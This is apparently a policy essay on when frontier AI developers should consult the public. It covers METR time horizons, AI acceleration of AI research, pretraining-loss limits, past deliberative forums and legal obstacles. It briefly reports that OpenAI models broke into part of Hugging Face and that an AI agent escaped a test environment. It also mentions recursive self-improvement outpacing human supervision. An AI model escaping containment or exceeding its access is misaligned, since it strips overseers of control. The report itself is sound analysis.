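A simple version of the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance with a four-hour task and a 20% chance with a 16-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is one hour, so a law would have to specify the success rate. For consultation, 50% is a reasonable choice, because a criminal whose attack fails can often try again.

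A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the model works alone. Models usually finish several times faster. The model has an even chance of success on average across such tasks, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

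### The latest figures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might be speeding up. Growth has since sped up, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The figures for the two Claude models below come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

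| Model | METR added its estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The horizon grew about 6.5 times in the ten months from o3 to Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every four months.

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks and there were few harder ones to test it on. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure above 16 hours.

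### Why the measurement is getting harder

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Testers often estimate how long a task would take a person, partly because timing people on long tasks is expensive. To time three people on each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours apiece, METR would have to pay for 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than one person does in a year. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks.

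Long tasks are also harder to mark. A computer can check whether a program runs, but a person has to judge whether a research plan is good. According to Newsroom America, METR's update included more open-ended tasks of this sort, and models did worse on them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

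Outside analysts disagree about how much to trust time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from test scores with figures for real work inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

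Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do a programmer's job for a day and a half. METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than most work, and compares its human testers to new hires who don't yet know the project. But a measure can work as a trigger without predicting office work, provided it rises when models become more capable of acting alone, and the time horizon has done that.

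### A consultation at every fourfold increase

Suppose a law required consultation each time the best time horizon had quadrupled since the last consultation. Quadrupling takes two doublings, so consultation would be due every eight months at the current rate of one doubling every four months, and every 14 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

If the law counted from Opus 4.6, with its 12 hours in February 2026, the steps would be:

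| Step | Time horizon | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| First | 48 hours | October 2026 |
| Second | 192 hours, nearly five working weeks | June 2027 |
| Third | 768 hours, about 19 working weeks | February 2028 |

The law would have to say whose improvements trigger a consultation. If five developers each had to consult whenever their own models improved fourfold, there would be seven or eight consultations a year. If only the first model in the industry to reach each fourfold step triggered one, there would be one or two.

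Measurement error is a bigger problem. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 covers a twelvefold range, so nobody could have said whether the model was one or two steps above a three-hour predecessor. The first step, at 48 hours, is also three times the most METR could measure reliably in May.

Equal ratios can also represent very different gains, as in the earlier example of agents finding software vulnerabilities. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

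The alternative is an absolute step, such as the first model that can do a task that takes a skilled person a 40-hour week. People can picture a week's work and discuss what it would mean for a machine to do it unsupervised, whereas "four times the last model" means little to anyone who doesn't know what the last model could do. If METR's time estimates are off by a factor of 2.3, a 40-hour trigger would come about five months early or late at the current doubling time. That error is tolerable for a class consultation, which covers a kind of model rather than a particular one.

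An absolute threshold can trigger consultation only once, so a law could set several in advance, at a week, a month and a year of work. At the current pace, AI systems would reach the second about eight months after the first, and the third about 14 months after that.

Comparing two models can still help when their capabilities exceed what an absolute scale can measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others had achieved after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison did not require knowing how long the task would take without AI. But if a law required consultation only when a model was twice as helpful as the last one, two such upgrades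 in a row would not trigger it, though together they would make people 3.2 times as fast.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The pilot's task was a small piece of AI research, and the ability to do such research is the one that worries many researchers most. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI (recursive self-improvement), progress could become too fast for people to supervise. Bystanders have a stake in this because the sooner the next model arrives, the less time governments, hospitals and banks have to prepare for each new danger.

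Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model meets this threshold when overall progress in capabilities is, or is about to be, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly be due to AI doing research rather than to more chips or other resources.

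A trigger set at "twice as fast" would be reached much earlier if it measured researchers' output than if it measured overall AI progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that AI had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree. Overall progress could still have been far from doubling, because researchers also need computers to run experiments, and AI does not make those more plentiful. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take roughly a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work.

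### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and concluded that the evidence did not support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic had judged its own progress partly from a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the claim because of later evidence about what the model could not do.

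In a later and much closer examination, METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

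The public part of the evidence is a capability index, which combines many tests into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain the need for one: a single test soon stops being informative, because a bad model and a terrible model can both score 0%, and before long every good model scores nearly full marks. On Anthropic's version of the index, METR found that:

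- scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8;
- other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9;
- the figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models;
- AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which METR called a guess.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Other abilities may not be improving at the same rate, because Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

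It is unclear whether these results meet a threshold of two. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. But 1.9 is slightly below two, and the interval extends well to either side. If AI caused 80% of the 0.9 increase, it added about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised progress to 1.7 times the old rate. A law would need to specify whether the threshold applies to the whole acceleration or only to AI's share.

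Anthropic's own statements were also inconsistent. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called it plausible that it had already exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. A consultation that depended on the company's public statements would not have started in August.

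Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they have not seen most of the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up, which is a fair concern, since helping them would add to the risk METR was studying. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the kind of evidence that was missing, but readers cannot check the conclusions against that evidence.

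### Proposals to publish more

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measures that every frontier company could publish (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists them as how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own current figures and plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company to check them.

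The measure of oversight could be a useful trigger when combined with the measure of AI's share of research. If AI did most of a company's research but people reviewed all its important actions, the public would have less to worry about than if AI did half and nobody checked. A law could require consultation when AI's share passed a threshold, with a lower threshold for companies with weak oversight.

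Anthropic can stop publishing its figures at any time. A proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would remove that choice by requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported in October that the proposal would give the US government a closer look at AI's role in that work. Disclosure gives notice without consulting the public, but a regulator needs it to apply a research trigger.

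### The internal-deployment gap

Rules that apply only at release also do not cover internal research automation, because a company can use a model for research without selling it or letting anyone outside see it.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in August and uses it to help build a better one, which it finishes in November and releases in January. If consultation were required only before release, the public would be consulted on the second model, shortly before January. It would have no say over the first, even if that model did more to speed up AI development than anything the company sold.

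Companies now do something close to this. The figures Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reported that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. OpenAI's figures also included an unreleased model. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR added the internal models.

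A model can also cause harm more directly before release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into part of Hugging Face.

*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A consultation trigger would therefore have to apply before release, and the two obvious points are the start of training and the first internal use.

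Consulting the public before training leaves every option open, including not building the model. But the developer has to forecast the model's abilities, much as virus researchers had to predict their results. Companies also abandon many training runs, so people would waste time discussing models that never existed.

Testers can measure a model by the time its developer first uses it internally. A law that set the trigger at that point would need to distinguish use from testing, since a developer cannot test a model without running it. It could allow tests on isolated computers and apply the trigger when the developer first lets the model work on other models or gives it access to the company's own systems.

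The main objection to either is competition. A consultation would reveal to rivals a model that its developer might have preferred to keep secret, and rivals abroad could keep working while it lasted. A pause at this stage is possible, however. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. It does not follow that companies could sustain a pause of several months for every internal model.

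It would be more practical for a regulator to ask the public, in a class consultation, how far companies should let AI run AI research, what oversight they should keep, and when they should stop. Each company would then privately tell the regulator before it first used a more capable model internally. The regulator would apply the agreed conditions and consult the public again only if a model went beyond them.

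### Loss, perplexity and OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's proposal could apply before release, because it depends on the first stage of training, called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average across the text. Perplexity is another way to express the same result:

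perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77, and its perplexity is e<sup>0.77</sup>, or about 2.2. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A week later Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea and called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Under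 their plan, limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute: it improves when a developer finds a more efficient training method, while compute stays the same or falls. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter who considers perplexity a much better guide for this reason. Pachocki also accepted a real disadvantage by showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

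*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined the 13 models in OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A law requiring consultation each time loss fell by 0.05 would have required one every 27 months at the old pace and every four months at the new one.

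OpenAI left the most important details open. A shared limit would need a starting value, someone to check compliance, a penalty for exceeding it, and a shared text on which to test every model. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own computer code, so, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the numbers. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far AI may exceed people, but there is no obvious way to convert perplexity into such a limit. Members of the public could not sensibly choose between a perplexity of 2.4 and 2.3, though they could have a view on whether a machine should be able to run a company or a laboratory unaided.

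### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's examples, as oaoage gives them, compare loss with the capability index:

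| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Claude Sonnet gained ten points with almost no change in loss. The OpenAI models are even stronger evidence against a limit based on loss alone. If companies had agreed not to release models with a loss below 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

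Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure by changing the training data or the format of the test. Under a limit, a company would want its loss to look high. It could leave some text resembling the test out of pretraining and teach the model the same material afterwards, when it would no longer count.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss would change what companies work on. A developer that had reached the permitted loss could still improve its model through reinforcement learning and would put more effort into that, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

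These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan also wants a combination, which would include general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and he offered to share data with OpenAI. The two companies agree on more than the exchange suggests. Neither proposal gives the public a role in setting the limits.

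### The four tests, measure by measure

Testers can measure a model's time horizon before release if the developer gives them access, but METR needs at least one or two weeks per model and publishes results only once a model is public. By August 2026 it had no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Time horizon is a fairly good measure of changes that matter to the public, since a model that can work alone for a long time can do more harm without anyone noticing. However, it covers mostly software and would miss a model that was good only at biology. A developer could also avoid the trigger by giving testers a version that performs below its full ability, so the law would need to require independent testing with full access. If consultation were required when time horizons reached a week, a month and a year of work, it would be rare.

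**Research acceleration** does best on the public's stake and worst on timing. Nobody can measure how much a model has sped up research until researchers have used it for a while. METR needed 11 weeks and a company's cooperation to produce an estimate with a wide margin of error. Developers could also avoid this trigger easily, because they hold the evidence and can redact it. Each company would rarely meet the threshold, perhaps once for each doubling. The measure would suit a class consultation that begins when progress seems likely to double, well before anyone can prove that it has.

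A developer knows a model's **pretraining loss** as soon as pretraining ends and can predict it beforehand, so it is the only one of these measures that could work as a trigger before the model exists. But it is a poor measure of what the public cares about, and companies could avoid the trigger by using reinforcement learning to add capability after pretraining. The number of consultations would also be hard to control, since the pace at which loss falls has changed sevenfold in a single year. A regulator could use loss alongside training compute to choose models for screening, including internal ones. A model with unusually low loss for its compute would deserve an early look, because its developer has probably found a better way to train.

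## Whether consultation can work at the pace of AI releases

A trigger is useful only if the consultation it starts can finish in time to affect the release. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned public deliberations on AI, which Malkin and Alnemr review in *Big tech driven deliberative projects*. Several governments have also invited comments on AI policy. These exercises show that organisers can collect considered opinions from more than a thousand people in a weekend, but most of the questions were about how chatbots should behave or what rules a government should adopt.

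### Consultations already held

| Consultation | People | How they came to take part | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rules for a chatbot, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Sample matched to the population | At least 30 votes each, online |
| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Recruited by the polling firm YouGov | One weekend |
| Six companies' forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 in the US and India | Representative samples | Online discussions in November |
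| OpenAI's rules for its models, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Recruited, had to read English | 5 to 20 examples each |
| Global Dialogues, seven rounds | About 1,000 a round | Recruited online | 15 to 60 minutes |
| US government on downloadable weights, 2024 | 326 comments | Volunteers | 36 days |
| Colombia's AI roadmap, 2024 | 73 | Volunteers | 8 days |
| Australia on responsible AI, 2023 | 510 submissions | Volunteers | 64 days |

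Cost figures are harder to find, but the British consultation on mitochondrial donation cost £220,000. Five like it a year would cost £1.1 million, far less than the tens of millions of dollars it can cost to train one model.

Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence AI. As Huang, Siddarth and colleagues explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. Software then sorted them into two groups with different opinions, and gave each rule a score:

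score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A rule with 95% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.76, while a rule with 100% and 60% scores only 0.60, even though its average support could be almost as high. The cut-off was about 0.72, which excluded rules that one group liked and the other did not. Anthropic trained a test model on the resulting rules. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own rules and did equally well on language and mathematics.

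Little of this reached Anthropic's products. The company said in 2024 that it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. A small internal team wrote the new rules it published in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts, according to the political theorist Hélène Landemore in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

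Meta's forums, run with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, involved much more discussion. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend in October 2023 when people in four countries considered 38 proposals. They met in small video groups, where software managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet members, and then put their questions to experts. Another 1,108 people answered the same surveys without deliberating, so the researchers could tell whether the discussions had changed opinions.

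Meta held a second forum on generative AI in October 2024, with 887 people from five countries, according to Meta's *Community forums*. In 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the forum on AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists what participants wanted but does not identify any decision that the companies changed.

OpenAI was more specific about what it did with the answers. It asked people to rank four possible replies to difficult prompts, then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports about 80% agreement between the two. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models could write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted the models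 to be allowed to tailor such content to individual voters, but OpenAI refused because someone could use it for mass manipulation. It also put off a decision on erotica for adults.

The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, a regular series of online discussions. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that the results have reached Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes. The samples are less representative than they look. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) scores them from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with the world's population. They score above 0.97 on gender and about 0.83 on continent, but only 0.34 on country, gender and age combined. The combined score can be much lower because a sample with the right shares of women and Indians may still include hardly any older Indian women.

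### How close any of them came to a release decision

None of these exercises asked whether a company should release a particular model. Three came fairly close.

In June 2023 OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the US public which AI risks worried them most. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* said the ranking would inform "model evaluations and release criteria". This was a plan, and it concerned release criteria in general, not a particular release.

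The Collective Intelligence Project also builds tests of AI models from public input, and reports that in 2025 these tests influenced companies' "release planning". It does not name a release that changed. It wants public input to be part of release decisions by 2027.

The US government's 2024 consultation asked about the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models. This was a good subject for a consultation on a whole class of models, but no release was on hold until it finished. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) found that the government's final report did not show how the comments had influenced it. They judged that none of the three governments they studied had been responsive to the public, though Australia did set up a temporary expert group after people asked for specialist oversight.

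Companies and governments have therefore shown that they can consult people about AI, but not that they will let the answers affect a launch.

### How much delay consultation would cause

Suppose a regulator has to consult on n releases a year, and each consultation takes D days. The average number running at the same time is:

nD / 365

If five releases a year each needed a 90-day consultation, 1.2 consultations would be open at once on average, which two teams of organisers could usually manage. If the regulator had to consult on a new model every week, almost 13 would be open at once, and the same members of the public, journalists and campaign groups could not follow them all. If only two releases a year met the trigger for consultation, the average would be 0.5.

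Developers care more about the wait than about the workload, which is what the formula measures. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, a 90-day wait means that the newest model on sale can handle tasks only about 60% as long as those the newest model awaiting release can handle. People who would benefit from the stronger model also have to wait, including those who would use it to find and fix security flaws.

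However, a fixed delay does not by itself slow progress. If every model that meets the trigger arrives 90 days late, the public is always 90 days behind, but the delay does not grow. It would grow if consultations formed a queue, or if developers needed customer feedback before they could build the next model.

The government consultations suggest that collecting comments often takes less time than responding to them. Australia accepted submissions for 64 days and then took another 166 to publish an interim response. The United States took comments for 36 days and published its report more than three months later. Colombia finished its roadmap only six days after closing its consultation, but the final version kept the structure and content of the draft. A law on AI releases would need to set deadlines for both the comments and the reply, and require the reply to address the main arguments.

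### Standing panels and an earlier start

Organisers could save time by recruiting a standing panel and teaching it the basics before a consultation is needed. YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people to find the 1,545 who took part in Meta's 2023 forum. In the British workshops on mitochondrial donation, participants spent the first of their two days learning the biology. The German-speaking part of Belgium already has a permanent citizens' council, which has chosen subjects for separate citizens' assemblies since 2019.

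For AI, a country might recruit 500 people for a year, teach them how developers test models, and invite 100 of them to consider each case. It would need to replace members regularly, because people who attend company briefings for years may start to think like the company.

The panel could also begin work while the model is still in training. Take a training run of 116 days, the length of the earlier example with 25,000 chips:

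1. The developer tells the regulator at the start what it expects the model to be able to do.
2. During training, the panel and anyone else who wishes to comment consider several possible results. They might accept general sale if the model cannot break into a small company's network, and access for vetted security firms only if it can.
3. The developer finishes training and tests the model. If the results match a case that the public has already discussed, the regulator can decide within days.
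4. If the results are worse than anyone expected, the panel meets again for a weekend, and the regulator replies within two weeks.

The longest wait under this procedure would be about three weeks. One drawback is that people would sometimes discuss models that the developer later abandoned. The procedure also depends on the developer giving an honest forecast, so the law should require a full consultation when the results fall far outside the forecast.

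A class consultation, repeated only when a new model goes beyond what people discussed, would avoid even this work for most models.

### What the public can know about a dangerous ability

Nobody can comment sensibly on a dangerous capability that the developer refuses to describe, but a detailed description could help someone use it to cause harm. In most cases, officials can deal with this by publishing how strong the capability is without explaining how to use it.

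Suppose in a test with a harmless microbe, 18 of 40 untrained volunteers produced a workable laboratory plan with the model's help, compared with 7 of 40 who had only a search engine. A regulator could publish those figures, the experts' opinion of how closely the test resembles a real threat, how often the safeguards failed, and the options for release. It would withhold the steps the volunteers found difficult, the prompts that got past the safeguards, and the names of the pathogens the model knew most about. For a cyber test, it could say how many simulated networks the model broke into without listing the flaws it used.

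A determined attacker or a competitor might still learn something from knowing that the ability exists. But if the developer releases the model, customers will soon discover much of what it can do, so the consultation mostly reveals this a few weeks earlier. The argument for secrecy is stronger when the developer may never release the model, or when publicity would alert criminals to a particular flaw before software companies had fixed it. A small panel with security clearance could consider those cases.

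### Letting AI agents deliberate for people

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, gave people an AI agent that interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. Such agents could take part in far more discussions than a person has time for, and could consider confidential information that a government would not show to the public.

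In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget between AI safety priorities, and rated their satisfaction out of 10:

| Process | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person joins a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An AI agent interviews the person, then joins the discussion | 6.9 |
| A single AI model interviews the person and writes the policy | 6.1 |

On a separate satisfaction questionnaire, the agents closed 68% of the gap between the single model and taking part in person. People rated being represented by the agents about as fair as speaking for themselves, but most preferred to speak for themselves. One complained that the agent "was steamrolled".

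That complaint points to a serious weakness. In almost 6,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people, agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents also did better when they spoke later, and those based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on four other companies' models. Someone who knew how to instruct an agent, or could pay for a better one, might therefore have more influence than a neighbour with equally strong views. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

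Using OpenAI's models to represent the public in a discussion of OpenAI's next release would create a conflict of interest. If the evidence were confidential, people also could not check whether the AI agent representing them had understood it, or reconsider their own views in light of it. Agents would be more useful for sorting thousands of comments, or for finding out which questions people want a human panel to discuss, than for giving consent on anyone's behalf.

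### What informed lay people can judge

Some evidence supports the sceptic's complaint that the public knows too little. Anthropic excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. The US government put nine main questions and 52 sub-questions to the public, and most people answered only a few of them.

People do better when organisers give them time, balanced information and a question they can answer. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants in the 2025 forum were happy for AI agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more willing to accept the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or asked for approval before completing an action. A release decision likewise requires judging which uses are acceptable and on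 what conditions. The Cambridge board, whose members had no experience in biology research, also added conditions that the experts had not required.

Deliberation can change opinions without pushing everyone in one direction. In Meta's 2023 forum, the statement that gained the most support was a criticism, that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data. Participants in all four countries did become more positive about AI, which might make a reader suspicious of a discussion organised by an AI company. The views of people who used chatbots and people who did not also moved closer together.

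This evidence is limited. OpenAI acknowledged that its participants judged each reply in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and none of the company forums asked lay people to assess evidence about a weapon or a cyberattack. A weekend would not qualify them to decide whether a laboratory trial was large enough, so independent experts should explain the evidence and how much they disagree about it. The panel can then say what it would accept if the more optimistic experts are right, and what precautions it wants in case they are wrong.

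### Campaigns, fake comments and biased organisers

An open invitation to comment attracts people with a strong interest in the subject. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the American consultation on model weights mostly reached people with a stake in whether models are open or closed. Similarly, the OECD's consultation on thresholds mostly reached people who already worked on thresholds. In Colombia, academics submitted 58% of the responses.

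AI makes it easier to fake public support. A language model can write 90,000 different letters, which are harder for officials to recognise as fake than 90,000 copies of a form letter. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model far weaker than today's to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received. People who tried to tell them from comments by humans did no better than chance.

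The best protection against mass submissions is to ignore the number of comments. A regulator can read comments for facts and arguments, which are useful whoever wrote them, and use a randomly selected panel to find out what people will accept. Submitting a million comments would then gain a company no votes on the panel.

Random selection does not remove every bias. Only about 9% of the people YouGov interviewed for Meta's forum took part, and they had all joined YouGov's survey panels voluntarily. People who answer online surveys for money may also ask a chatbot to write their replies. For a panel of 100, meeting in person would prevent much of this at little extra cost.

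The organisers can bias the result too. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, and OpenAI chose the prompts that people ranked. Anthropic's researchers wrote 21 statements to start the discussion. They also reduced the total number of statements from more than 1,100 to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and proposals they considered irrelevant. For example, they removed a proposal that AI should report illegal activity, on the grounds that the model had no way to do so. Each choice had a reasonable explanation, but when the decision is about a company's own product, an independent body should choose the questions, the experts and the participants.

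### Foreign rivals and models released elsewhere

A developer that has to wait may lose customers to one that does not. If an American company were six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival, a 90-day consultation would use up half its lead in the market.

The effect on research would be smaller, because the developer could still use the model internally and train the next one. It could also give vetted partners early access during the consultation so that they could repair security flaws. A country can apply the same rule to every company that sells there, as the EU does with its AI Act, so foreign developers would also have to wait. The country's own companies would then be at a disadvantage only in other markets.

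Downloadable models are a harder problem because once a developer abroad has published a model's weights, no consultation at home can remove them. If that model can already help a beginner plan a cyberattack, consulting the public for three months on a domestic model with the same ability would achieve very little. A law could therefore require consultation only when a release would add significantly to what people can already do with models they can download.

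That exemption has a drawback, because the least careful developer in the world would decide when everyone else could stop consulting. The regulator should therefore have to show that the foreign model is as capable and as easy to misuse as the one awaiting release before it waives the requirement. A similar score on a general test would not be enough. Even then, the regulator could usefully consult on a different question, such as how hospitals and water companies should prepare for a model that nobody can recall.

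### Free speech and antitrust law in the United States

American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking publication in advance instead of punishing unlawful publication afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for approving films, partly because it did not guarantee a quick court decision. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. It is less clear whether that protection extends to model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read. A consultation law would be easier to defend if it set a short, fixed deadline, allowed a prompt appeal and applied to what a model can do, not to the opinions it might express.

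Antitrust law is a problem mainly for voluntary schemes. If the leading developers agreed among themselves to delay their models until the public had commented, a customer or the government could accuse them of restricting supply. A safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety. If Congress required the wait, each company would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its competitors.

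### Landemore's plan for a global consultation

Landemore, who works at Yale and Oxford, proposes to use AI companies' own products to consult people on a much larger scale. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have around a billion users, and she argues that no government has ever been able to hold a two-way conversation with so many people. Her plan has three tiers:

1. AI models ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months.
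2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
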